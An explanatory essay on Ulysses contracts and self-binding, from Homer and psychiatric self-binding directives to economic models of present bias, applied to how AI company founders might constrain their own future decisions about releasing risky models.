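# Ulysses contracts and AI founders: the logic of binding one's own future judgment

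## What a Ulysses contract is

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person who expects to choose badly later limits their own choices in advance and tells other people to enforce that decision even if the person objects. The name comes from the Greek hero Odysseus, Ulysses in Latin, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song and survive. Psychiatrists and medical ethicists use the term for a patient's advance instruction to treat them during a future illness even if they refuse at the time. Philosophers and economists regard the arrangement as one form of precommitment, or self-binding, which means acting now to make a later choice impossible, less attractive or less likely. Someone who puts their alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom has precommitted, but to make a Ulysses contract they would also have to tell a flatmate to get them out of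 bed even if they object.

The idea applies to AI because some founders of AI companies said that money and competition would distort their later decisions about safety, and set up boards, trusts and policies meant to resist that. The details of how founders bind themselves determine whether doing so makes sense and what outsiders can infer about how dangerous the founders really think the technology is. The original story of Ulysses helps show which details matter.

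### The ropes, the wax and the order

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's 1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens beguile every man who comes near them, and that a man who approaches in ignorance and hears them never gets home. She tells him to row past and to stop his comrades' ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should bind him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should bind him "with yet more bonds". Ulysses passes this on to the crew, but he says that Circe told him to listen, when she had only allowed it.

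Near the island the wind drops and the men start rowing. Ulysses softens some wax and plugs the men's ears with it. The men then tie him up. The Sirens call him by name and promise that he will leave a wiser man, since they know everything that happens on earth. He wants to hear more and signals with his eyebrows for the crew to free him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, tie him tighter. Once the song is out of hearing, the men take the wax from their ears and untie him.

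Four parts of this story recur in every binding: a forecast of one's own later choice, a device, a trigger and a release.

The person must foresee a preference that they already reject, because people's wants change all the time without giving them any reason to bind themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, pointed out that someone who has just eaten breakfast has little interest in dinner but can still order it sensibly. A traveller who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure his hotel room has a television. Schelling's subject is the traveller who asks for a room without a television because he knows he will want to watch it.

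The device is the concrete means of binding, and Homer's story has two. The ropes stop Ulysses from going to the Sirens, although he still hears their song and is tempted. The crew need no ropes because wax keeps them from hearing it. Jon Elster, the philosopher who did most to develop the theory of self-binding, sorted such devices in *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his 2000 book. People can remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or keep themselves from knowing they exist. The wax comes close to the last of these. It also helps keep Ulysses tied up, since a crew that could hear the song might well untie him and steer for the Sirens' meadow.

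The trigger is the condition under which a binding takes effect, together with whoever judges that the condition holds. For the extra ropes, the trigger is simply Ulysses asking to be freed. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) writes that he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both are their captain, but the earlier one gets his way because he told the crew in advance what the later one would say, and told them to treat the request as the signal to tie him tighter. This works as long as he could have no good reason to ask, but if the mast had caught fire, the same order would have made the crew add more rope.

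Release means how a binding can end and who can end it. Here the crew decide, and Ulysses has no say. Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears know the singing has faded, but presumably they go by distance. The timing matters because the next danger is close. Shortly after the men untie him, Ulysses is walking the deck, encouraging the rowers and telling the steersman how to get past Scylla and Charybdis, which would have been harder to do while tied to the mast.

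### Elster's conditions for binding oneself

Elster's first book on the subject, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, appeared in 1979. A perfectly rational sailor, he argued, would have no need of ropes. Ulysses did need them, but he was no plaything of his desires either, since he reached by a detour what the rational sailor would have reached directly. Elster summed up the predicament as "being weak and knowing it". He gave no one-sentence definition of self-binding. Christina Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions as precommitments, sets out the five conditions that he wanted any definition to respect. In paraphrase:

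1. The person carries out one decision at an earlier time in order to raise the probability of carrying out another decision at a later time.
2. If the earlier act changes the options open at the later time, the new set of options must not include the whole of the old one.
3. The earlier act sets up some causal process in the external world.
4. The earlier act meets less resistance than the later decision would have met without it.
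5. The earlier act is something the person does, as opposed to something they leave undone.

Schelling's hotel guest meets all five. He asks for a room without a television so that he will not stay up watching. Asking takes one sentence at the front desk, at an hour when he has no wish to watch anything. When the film starts, he cannot watch it in bed because there is no television in the room.

A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home will smoke less that day, but she has not bound herself, because she did not leave them there for that purpose. A smoker who throws his packs away and refuses to buy more has bound himself. The second condition excludes ordinary saving, because someone who gives up restaurant meals this spring to pay for a holiday will have more options in August.

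Rothwell reads this second condition quite strictly, so that a proper binding has to be more or less irreversible. In her example, a man who misuses his prescription drugs and puts the bottle in another room has not precommitted, since he can always fetch it. A man who asks the pharmacist to dispense a few pills at a time has done something closer to what Elster had in mind. Elster's wording seems to allow weaker bindings too. Suppose a smoker signs an agreement to pay a friend a hundred pounds for every cigarette. She can still smoke, but not without owing the money, so her original options have changed. Penalties like this one count as commitment devices, and a theory that left them out would miss many of the ways people bind themselves.

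The third condition rules out what Elster called "decisions to decide", such as a New Year's resolution. He did not think resolutions always fail, but someone who has broken the same one five years in a row has fairly good evidence that they will break it again. The fourth condition rules out the case of a chain smoker who joins a gym to build the discipline to quit, then finds that going to the gym takes the same willpower she lacked. Under the fifth, a man who grew up in a village without a bar and never moved away has not bound himself against drink. Elster's reason was that wanting to stay in a state is no evidence that a person would have chosen to enter it. He admitted that the line between acts and omissions is hard to draw.

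The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the third condition with the case of a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend. The friend decides at midnight whether to let the drinker drive home, so he is not a causal mechanism, and the drinker did not settle the matter when he handed over the keys. Waldron imagines that the drinker's infant child falls ill at the party, and that everyone else there is drunk or has no licence. Should the friend give the keys back? Rothwell replies that the drinker asked for a refusal, and that his loss of control at midnight is the purpose of the arrangement.

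Her reply is fair as far as it goes. Still, Waldron's observation holds for every Ulysses contract, because the device always includes somebody else's judgment. Homer's crew come as near to machinery as people can, since the wax shuts out the Sirens and also any argument that Ulysses might make. A friend at a party hears all the arguments, and so does a board of directors. (Elster himself came to doubt that his account carries over from individuals to whole societies and their constitutions.)

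### Promises, intentions and threats

A promise gives someone else a claim, which that person can waive. If a smoker promises her brother that she will quit, he can release her from the promise. In a Ulysses contract, the crew make the promise and Ulysses holds the claim, so by the usual rules he could release them whenever he liked. Suppose we promise a man that we will frustrate him later, even if he releases us from the promise. Schelling asked whether we must keep it once he does release us, and whether we even may. Someone who makes a Ulysses contract is trying to give up, in advance, the power to waive a promise made for their own benefit, and it is not obvious that anyone can do that.

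The philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) argues in *Rational Self-Commitment* that a plain intention can be enough to bind a person, without a second person or a device. In his example, Ulysses is an office worker going home to Penelope and dinner, and his route passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. On Elster's account, he should take another street. Verbeek thinks that deciding to go home can be enough. People make plans because they will lack the time or the clear head to weigh everything when they have to act, and a plan settles the question until new information turns up. Once Ulysses has decided, he can still walk into the bar, but doing so would be irrational.

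Resolute choice means keeping to an earlier plan by decision alone. Its advantage over self-binding is that it removes no options, but it works only for people who can rely on themselves to follow their plans. Verbeek explicitly excludes the man who expects his will to fail at the door of the bar, and that man still needs to take a different street to avoid the bar. Economists have formally modeled such conflicts between earlier and later preferences since the 1950s.

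Threats are easier to confuse with self-binding, partly because Schelling, in his earlier work on bargaining and war, made "commitment" the standard word for them. The usual example is a general who burns the bridge behind his army. The enemy sees that the army cannot retreat, expects it to fight to the end, and may decide not to attack. The general trusts his future judgment and expects that he would rightly choose to retreat if the enemy attacked. He burns the bridge because the enemy expects this too.

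Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. As a rough test, a nonstrategic device would still work in secret, while a strategic one would not. A general who burns the bridge behind him gives up his line of retreat for nothing if the enemy never learns of it, but the ropes would have held Ulysses even if the Sirens had been blind. The same act can serve both purposes. A company that binds itself in public may be trying to influence rivals, regulators and recruits as well as its own future managers.

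### The phrase in psychiatry

The practice is much older than the term. In *On Anger*, Seneca mentions people who know how they behave when they are ill and order others not to obey them then. *Can a Subject Consent to a 'Ulysses Contract'?* (1982), an article by Morton Winston, Sally Winston, Paul Appelbaum and Nancy Rhoden in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, is an early use of the term.

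The article was about a patient known as J.S. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells his case. He had agreed in advance to take part in a trial of an experimental medication, but later refused. On legal advice that the refusal had to stand despite what he had agreed to before, the research unit took him out of the trial. When he was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

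Accounts differ on when discussion of Ulysses contracts began. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, place the first discussions in the 1980s, in connection with recurrent mania. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, write that people have promoted such arrangements since the 1970s. Both may be right if the practice had advocates before it had a settled name. Lundahl and colleagues list competing names, including "psychiatric will" and "binding voluntary commitment".

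The current technical term is self-binding directive, a document in which a patient instructs clinicians to overrule a refusal of treatment during a future severe episode of illness. It has all four parts of the Homeric arrangement. The patient, having been through earlier episodes, forecasts another refusal. The device is compulsory admission or medication, the trigger is a set of symptoms that clinicians must recognise, and the release comes when the crisis ends. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* distinguishes these documents from standard psychiatric advance directives in two ways. Patients consent in advance to compulsory care, and they cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

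Three similar cases are not Ulysses contracts. The first, which Lundahl and colleagues exclude, is an agreement between a patient and a ward that depends on the patient's cooperation at the time. The second is compulsory treatment that the patient never asked for. Schelling describes a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick* in which three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, and Ahab pleads with them to stop. He seems to bear them no grudge afterwards, but in Schelling's telling he had given them no instruction beforehand. The third is irrevocable consent to infection controls by people who receive animal organs. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects the label for this case. These patients do not expect any period of impaired judgment, so their consent lacks the forecast that a Ulysses contract requires.

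The law has been cautious about such contracts because of an ethical dispute over whether a patient's earlier wishes should ever outrank their present ones. Lundahl and colleagues report that in the United States a physician can override such a contract in an emergency, and that in practice the documents serve as advice. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few patients complete one.

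### Founders of AI companies

The founders of several AI companies likewise expected that, once large sums of money and rival laboratories were involved, they or their successors would find reasons to accept risks they would earlier have refused. This pressure has no natural end, unlike a manic episode or the Sirens' song, so the terms of release are harder to write. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as part of their company's sale to Google in 2014. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect a majority of the company's board.

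## What an agent must believe before binding itself

Binding has a price even when it goes well. While Ulysses listened to the Sirens, his ship had no captain, and he could not have helped if a storm had come up. Anyone who accepts a price like that must think something worse would happen without the ropes. More exactly, they need to believe four things:

1. When the time comes, I will choose differently from how I now want to choose.
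2. The different choice will be an error.
3. The device will probably hold, and it is worth its cost.
4. Deciding now and sticking to the decision will not be enough.

If any one of these is missing, the agent has no reason to bind itself. In Verbeek's example, an office worker passes a bar on his way home, and his friends call out to him. If he still prefers dinner with Penelope at that point, he can wave and walk on, and he doesn't need to have decided this beforehand.

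The agent must also believe that its later judgment will be mistaken, a condition that is easier to overlook. Verbeek's example is Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys suddenly seek them out, and expects to do the same. He has no reason to take a vow against it, because what is good for a boy can change between eleven and sixteen. Similarly, a founder who opposes a release today may expect to favour it in three years because the safety tests will have improved. If she binds herself against that change of mind, she only stops herself from using what she learns.

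Before binding itself, an agent must believe that its future judgment is likely to fail, that the constraint will work, and that the constraint will do less harm than the failure it prevents. A dieter who reliably keeps her resolutions doesn't need to lock the biscuit tin. If she does need a lock, it won't help while she keeps the key in her pocket. Moving to a village forty miles from the nearest shop would keep her away from biscuits, but the inconvenience would be far worse than eating them.

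Evidence for one of these beliefs is rarely evidence for the others. A founder could be certain that money will distort her judgment and still see no point in appointing trustees, because she expects them to give in too.

### Strotz on plans that come apart

People can change their choices even when nothing unexpected has happened. The economist Robert Strotz explained why in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with Ulysses' order to be tied up. Strotz imagined a man who spreads a fixed stock of goods over the coming years in the way that looks best to him today. He concluded that the man generally won't follow this plan, even if his wants and means turn out exactly as he foresaw.

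The problem comes from discounting, or giving a benefit less weight because it lies in the future. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that is his birthday, the reason applies equally in March and August. But if he cares less about it in March merely because September is far off, he will give it more weight as the day approaches, and he may then rank his plans differently.

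Discounting for distance avoids this only if each extra year of delay shrinks a benefit by the same factor, k, so that a benefit t years away has the weight k^t. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958 gives the two years the weights k and k². When 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and k. The ratio is the same, so he confirms his plan.

Suppose instead that he gives the present a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4 (invented numbers). In 1956 he values a pound's worth of pleasure in 1958 at 80 per cent of the same pleasure in 1957. A year later, although he has learned nothing new, he values it at only 50 per cent, and he spends some of what he had set aside for 1958.

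Strotz did not think this conflict with oneself was plainly irrational, but he thought a rational person would take it into account. Someone who fails to notice it becomes a spendthrift, while one who does notice can precommit or use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow. For example, a man who knows he would abandon a strict diet can plan a mild one. Similarly, instead of binding herself, a founder who expects to release a dangerous model once she has one can decline to build it, or decline the investment that would make it hard to withhold.

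Strotz found many examples of precommitment in ordinary life. People saved through Christmas clubs that paid very little interest. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The United States Army of his day offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which suited men who wanted the army's security, but only later.

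He also expected people who had bound themselves to regret it later, at least for a moment, since otherwise the binding would have had no purpose. A founder's complaints about her own board are therefore poor evidence that she was wrong to create it. (They are no evidence that she was right, either.)

Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that people do not know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

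### Present bias, and what people believe about it

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, they suggest, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April most people would put it off. They call this tendency present bias and describe it with two numbers, β (beta) and δ (delta). Seen from today, a stream of benefits u is worth

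u(today) + β × [δ × u(next period) + δ² × u(the period after) + …]

δ is the constant discount factor from Strotz's consistent case and represents ordinary patience. β is an extra discount on everything in the future. If β equals 1, the person discounts at a constant rate and keeps to their plans, but if it is below 1, their preferences shift whenever part of the future becomes the present.

Consider a founder whose company will finish a new model next year. If she proceeds with the release, the company will gain 10 units at once, in revenue and prestige, and lose 16 units later, when the harm appears. Holding back is worth zero. Let δ be 1, so that she has no ordinary impatience, and let β be 0.5. Today both the gain and the harm are in the future, so she halves both:

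0.5 × (10 − 16) = −3

She opposes the release. When the model is ready, the gain is immediate, and she halves only the harm:

10 − 0.5 × 16 = +2

She now releases it. No test result has changed, and no argument has persuaded her.

Whether she foresees this depends on a third number, the bias she believes she will have, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) write as β̂ (beta-hat) in *Choice and Procrastination*. A sophisticated person predicts her bias correctly (β̂ = β), while a naive person expects to have none (β̂ = 1) and so to behave in future exactly as she would now like to. Most people probably fall between the two, knowing that they have a problem but underestimating it.

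The founder predicts that she will release the model only if 10 − 16β̂ is above zero, that is, if β̂ is below 0.625. If she believes that her bias will be 0.7, she expects to value the release at −1.2 and to turn it down, so she sees no reason to bind herself. But her bias is actually 0.5, and next year she releases the model. If she had correctly predicted 0.5, she would have given up as much as 3 units today to rule the release out.

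A founder who partly foresees her bias can end up worse off than one who doesn't foresee it at all. Suppose she believes that her bias will be 0.6. She then expects the release to tempt her by only 0.4 units, so she arranges a penalty of 1 unit, payable on the day of release. The real temptation is 2 units, so she releases the model and pays the penalty as well. A naive founder would also have released it, but with no penalty to pay. A penalty due on the day of release would stop the first founder if it exceeded 2 units. If it fell due later, she would halve it along with the harm, so it would have to exceed 4.

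Foresight can also do damage when no commitment device is available. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied people who must do a pleasant thing exactly once, such as seeing a film, and who would gain by waiting. Naive people wait, at least for a while, because they overestimate their later patience. Sophisticated people know they will give in near the end, which makes waiting seem less worthwhile, so they give in a little earlier. Because they foresee this too, they give in earlier still. Managers who are sure their company will release a model sooner or later could easily reason the same way.

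Setting up a binding takes effort now and brings benefits later, so a biased person may put it off. In their later paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that giving someone a better option can lead them to do nothing. The person drops the adequate task they would have done today, plans to do the better but more laborious one soon, and never starts it. In the same way, a founder who keeps redesigning the perfect trust might never sign an ordinary one. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou notes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that suitable devices can be hard to find, and that even someone seriously concerned about their procrastination may procrastinate over dealing with it.

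### Why the later choice counts as an error

Present bias explains why the founder will choose differently later, without showing that her later choice would be wrong. At the moment of release, she values the release at +2, so she is choosing correctly by the standards she has then.

Strotz illustrated this difficulty by comparing a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. Each head of the family has his own favourites, and Strotz saw no neutral way to decide whose wishes should count. In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about how to divide things between future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly take a similar view, judging a person's behaviour by what that person would want for their future if fully informed.

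For the founder, this means that her judgment is better today because she has less at stake. That is a reasonable presumption when money is about to arrive. But if she will also know more next year, the presumption is not enough, and she needs separate evidence that her later judgment will be mistaken.

A series of choices can also be a mistake even when no single choice in it is. Andreou imagines a man who wants to be as slim as he was at his wedding and does not discount the future at all. One bite of a brownie will make no visible difference to his figure, so he is right each time that the bite is worth having, and he never loses the weight. A company could reason the same way about a series of models, each slightly riskier than the last. Its managers would need to bind themselves even though they could defend each decision. Andreou thinks Ulysses contracts suit such problems particularly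 well.

The β–δ model has a weakness that affects when to bind. Because β applies to everything except the present, a preference can flip only when one of the rewards becomes immediate. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, cites experiments in which preferences flip much earlier. Some people would rather have $50 after one year than $100 after three. When the experimenters delayed both payments by three years, the same people often no longer chose the $50, even though the wait between the payments was unchanged and neither payment was immediate in either case. If founders are like these subjects, their judgment may start to shift a year or more before a release, and a binding planned for just before the release will come too late.

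### Choosing between menus

So far the founder has had to predict her temptation. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) examines how temptation would show in a person's choices. It describes someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. A vegetarian restaurant serves only a vegetarian dish, x, so its menu is {x}. An ordinary restaurant also serves a hamburger, y, so its menu is {x, y}. In the morning, this person would rather eat x.

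Someone who never feels temptation judges a menu by its best dish, so adding a hamburger cannot make it worse. If a person strictly prefers the menu {x} to {x, y}, where y is the hamburger, they must expect the hamburger to tempt them. They may expect to eat it, or to resist it and find resisting unpleasant.

Gul and Pesendorfer capture both cases in one formula. Let u be how good a dish is by the morning's standards and v how strongly it tempts at lunchtime. The diner chooses the dish with the highest u + v, and the whole menu is worth

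(highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu)

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5 (these numbers are also invented). At the ordinary restaurant, the vegetarian dish scores 10 and the hamburger 9, so the diner picks the vegetarian dish. The menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, because resisting the hamburger takes away 5. The vegetarian restaurant is worth the full 10. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, its score rises to 12 and the diner picks it. The menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only hamburgers. In both cases the diner would rather eat at the vegetarian restaurant.

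The list of four beliefs therefore needs an exception. A founder who expects to turn down her investors every time they ask for a faster release may still want a rule that spares her the arguments. She binds herself to save effort, and her final choice would have been the same without the rule.

Gul and Pesendorfer also avoid Strotz's problem of the brothers. Their diner has the same preferences all day, so removing the hamburger makes her better off without harming any later self. But when temptation is too strong to resist, their model and Strotz's predict the same behaviour, so an observer who sees someone choose the vegetarian restaurant cannot tell whether the lunchtime self would have been making a mistake or simply disagreeing with the earlier one.

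Declining a commitment device also doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels no temptation. *Commitment and Self-Control*, which builds on their model, shows that temptation by more distant pleasures can remove the wish to bind oneself.

The opposite preference is at least as common. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one, and who may strictly prefer having both dishes on offer to having either alone. He showed that they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. For example, a diner who does not know how hungry she will be has a good reason to want the hamburger on the menu.

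Adding the hamburger can therefore make a menu worse for a diner who expects a craving she doesn't want to act on, or better for one who may have a good reason to order it. Most people who think about binding themselves are in both positions at once. A founder who fears she will release a dangerous model for money may also need to release a safe one quickly, perhaps to fix a fault in the model customers already use. If she gives a board the power to block releases, it may block the safe model as well as the dangerous one.

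### The founder's rule

The two sides fit into one calculation. Suppose the founder is deciding today whether to give an outside board a veto over risky releases. She needs six estimates:

- p, the chance that, if left free, she will make a corrupted decision, meaning one that interest or pressure has changed without new evidence or better reasoning
- L, the loss if she does
- q, the chance that the veto would block a good decision
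- F, the loss from blocking it
- r, the chance that the device holds when someone tests it
- c, the cost of setting it up and living with it

If she stays free, her expected loss is pL. If she binds herself, she pays c for certain. The device fails with probability 1 − r, and then the corrupted decision still goes through. It holds with probability r, and then it may block a good decision. Her expected loss is

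(1 − r)pL + rqF + c

Binding is better if this is smaller than pL. Rearranged, the condition is

r(pL − qF) > c

Suppose we use the invented values L = 100, q = 0.3, F = 20, r = 0.5 and c = 3. The expected loss from blocked good decisions is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the condition becomes 0.5 × (100p − 6) > 3, which is true when p is above 0.12. With these figures, a founder should bind herself if she sees more than a 12 per cent chance that she will make a corrupted decision, even if she thinks it unlikely.

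The threshold moves a good deal when one estimate changes and the others stay as they were:

| Change | Bind if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| The device always holds (r = 1) | 0.09 |
| The device holds one time in ten (r = 0.1) | 0.36 |
| Blocking a good decision is as bad as a corrupted one (F = 100) | 0.36 |
| A corrupted decision is ten times worse (L = 1,000) | 0.012 |

If L is large enough, even a very small chance p of corruption justifies binding. A founder who thinks a bad release could kill a great many people might therefore bind herself even if she is almost sure of her own integrity. An observer who sees this learns much more about the product pL than about p or L separately. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out a similar limit in models that follow Kreps, which typically cannot separate a person's beliefs about their future tastes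 from the tastes themselves.

But if qF is larger than pL, no device is worth having, and a more reliable one does more harm. This can happen when the later decision-maker will be much better informed. Economists study how much freedom to leave such a person in work on optimal delegation.

The rule uses a single r, which assumes that the device is equally likely to hold against bad decisions and good ones. But a real board might block a minor release and then give way when billions are at stake. Suppose that the veto holds against a corrupted decision only 20 per cent of the time but blocks a good one 80 per cent of the time when the two conflict. The condition becomes 0.2 × 100p − 0.8 × 6 > 3, which raises the threshold from 0.12 to 0.39, and a founder who considers only her board's general strength will miss this.

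All four beliefs appear in the rule. p reflects the chance that her choice will change for the worse, r reflects the quality of the device, and c reflects what she gives up by using it. Resolve also affects p, since a founder who can keep to her decision unaided is less likely to make the corrupted one. How far she may rely on her resolve is disputed.

### Can a rational agent simply keep to the plan?

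Elster treated preferring an option and choosing it as the same. On his view, a person who will prefer to enter a bar when they reach its door will go in unless something outside their mind stops them. Verbeek replies that a preference is a judgment about which option is better, and that people can act against this judgment when they have reason to doubt it.

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the best-known defence of resolve in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), by comparing how different agents end up. The sophisticated founder of the earlier example gives up as much as 3 units for a device that stops her from releasing the model. A resolute founder decides against the release and keeps to her decision. Both get the outcome they wanted in advance, but the resolute founder gives up nothing for it. McClennen thought it would be odd if rationality required people to give something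 up for devices they could do without.

Still, when the day comes, the resolute founder values the release at +2. Why should her decision from last year outweigh what she wants now?

Gregory Kavka tested this with an imaginary offer in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. The billionaire forbids commitment devices, such as a contract that would ruin you if you did not drink.

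You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and that drinking will then change nothing except your health. Kavka concluded that you cannot intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do, however much you would gain from intending it. If he is right, people can make themselves say that they will do something, but they cannot form a real intention just because having it would be useful.

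David Gauthier disagreed in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He held that a person should carry out a plan if adopting and following it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so a rational person would drink, and because they know they would drink, they can form the intention.

Gauthier's test gives less support to the founder. At the moment of release, she values keeping to her plan at 0 and releasing the model, which she would have done without the plan, at +2. By her values at that moment, the plan has made her worse off, so the test gives her no reason to follow it. Unlike the person with the toxin, the founder has undergone a change in values, and she made the plan to guard against that change.

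The result changes if the plan has already brought benefits. Suppose that good researchers joined the company because its founder sincerely intended to hold back dangerous models, and that their work has been worth 5 units. Keeping to the plan then leaves her better off than never having had it (5 against 2), so Gauthier would tell her to hold back. But the researchers have already done the work, just as the million is already in the account. Anyone who shares Kavka's view will expect her to notice that she can keep the 5 and also take the 2 by abandoning the plan.

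Verbeek defends resolve without relying on such gains. Critics object to bootstrapping, the idea that people can create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. He accepts that decisions create reasons and denies that this is always absurd. Suppose a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, and decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat, but only because of her decision. For temptation, he draws on the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows them because the doctor is better placed to judge, and the tired man outside the bar can defer to his own judgment on leaving the office for the same reason.

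Ainslie explains willpower differently. He argues that people resist temptation when they treat the present choice as a sign of how they will choose in similar cases later. For the founder, one release is worth +2 when the model is ready. If she thinks that releasing it now means she will also release the next dangerous model, she must add that later release, which she values today at −3. The total is −1, so she holds back without a commitment device. The example makes restraint easier by setting δ = 1, which means she already cares a good deal about distant consequences, and Ainslie criticizes β–δ models for having to assume such patience. This reasoning also fails once she decides that this release is a special case, and a founder can usually find something special about a new model.

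Andreou surveys the arguments for resoluteness and largely favours it. If rational agents can resolve on a course and reliably follow it, then spending resources to remove or penalise the alternatives "may be a needlessly roundabout route". Commitment devices might be needed only to compensate for irrational failures of resolve.

This challenges founders less than it may appear to. A founder who expects pressure to corrupt her judgment is predicting such a failure, and she needs protection from it even if a perfectly rational person would not. Her resolve also does nothing to restrain her successors.

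Every sensible account of resolve, including Verbeek's, lets a planner reconsider when new information turns up. This exception creates a more serious problem, because the founder herself decides what counts as new information. If money has distorted her judgment, she may sincerely regard a rival's product launch, or an encouraging but weak test result, as a discovery that frees her from the plan, without feeling that she is giving in to anything.

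How a particular founder should settle the dispute depends on how often her resolve would hold. Suppose she puts the chance of serious temptation at 30 per cent. If she expects to resist it two times out of three, her chance of a corrupted decision is 10 per cent. That is below the 12 per cent threshold in the invented example, so she should rely on resolve. If she expects to resist only half the time, the chance is 15 per cent, and she should bind herself.

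## What AI founders expected to change their judgment

The founder's rule has a single number, p, for the chance that she will later make a corrupted decision. To estimate it, she needs some idea of what could change her decision. There are four possibilities:

1. She comes to want other things, such as money or power.
2. Her beliefs bend towards her interests, so that a release that would make her rich also begins to look safe.
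3. Other people come to decide, because she has left or because investors or staff can overrule her.
4. Rivals change what each option costs, so that holding back prevents less harm or loses more business.

Suppose that a release would again bring 10 units at once and cost 16 later, and that the founder at first weighs the two equally. She values the release at 10 − 16 = −6 and opposes it. Any of the four changes can reverse this:

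| What changes | Value of the release |
|---|---|
| With the revenue in reach, she cares only half as much about the later harm | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| She comes to believe that the harm will be only 8 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| A successor who counts only revenue takes over | +10 |
| A rival is about to release a similar model, which will do 10 units of the harm anyway | 10 − 6 = +4 |

The company releases the model in every case, but only the changes in the founder's wants and beliefs corrupt her own judgment. The successor may be choosing as he always would have. When the rival moves, the founder still has her old values and an accurate view of the danger, and she is right that holding back would now prevent only 6 units of harm.

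An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether the founder cares less about the harm or expects less of it, since both lead to +2, and she may not know either. People sometimes notice that they have started to care about money, but a biased belief feels like an ordinary conclusion from the evidence.

A device that guards against one change may do nothing about another, or make it worse. If the founder distrusts her own future wants and beliefs, she can give a veto to someone who owns no shares. If she distrusts her successors, she has a reason to keep power herself for as long as she can. Neither approach helps much against a rival who will release a similar model whatever she does.

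### Experiments on self-serving judgment

Economists and psychologists have studied beliefs bent by self-interest as "self-serving bias." *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews the best-known experiments, which the two ran with colleagues. They used a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students received the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps, and one student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a judge who had read the same papers had awarded, and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. Each also wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement.

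In the first study, with 160 students, the plaintiffs' guesses of what the judge would award were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants', and their figures for a fair settlement were about $17,700 higher. The students had no reason to misstate their guesses, since the other side never saw them and they were paid for accuracy. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle, and failing to settle cost both students money.

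A second study varied when 94 pairs of students learned their roles. When they knew before reading the papers, their guesses differed by about $18,600 and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6 per cent when they found out afterwards. Most of the bias apparently arose during the reading, when students who already had a side gave more weight to whatever helped it. A founder could take this as advice to decide, before she has a model to sell, which test results would rule out a release.

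Warning students about the bias before the negotiation did not bring their guesses closer together. They began to expect bias from the other side, but apparently not from themselves. In a further experiment, when students had to list the weaknesses of their own case, their guesses were about $4,700 apart, compared with $21,800 for students who made no list. Only 4 per cent of their negotiations failed, compared with 35 per cent without the list.

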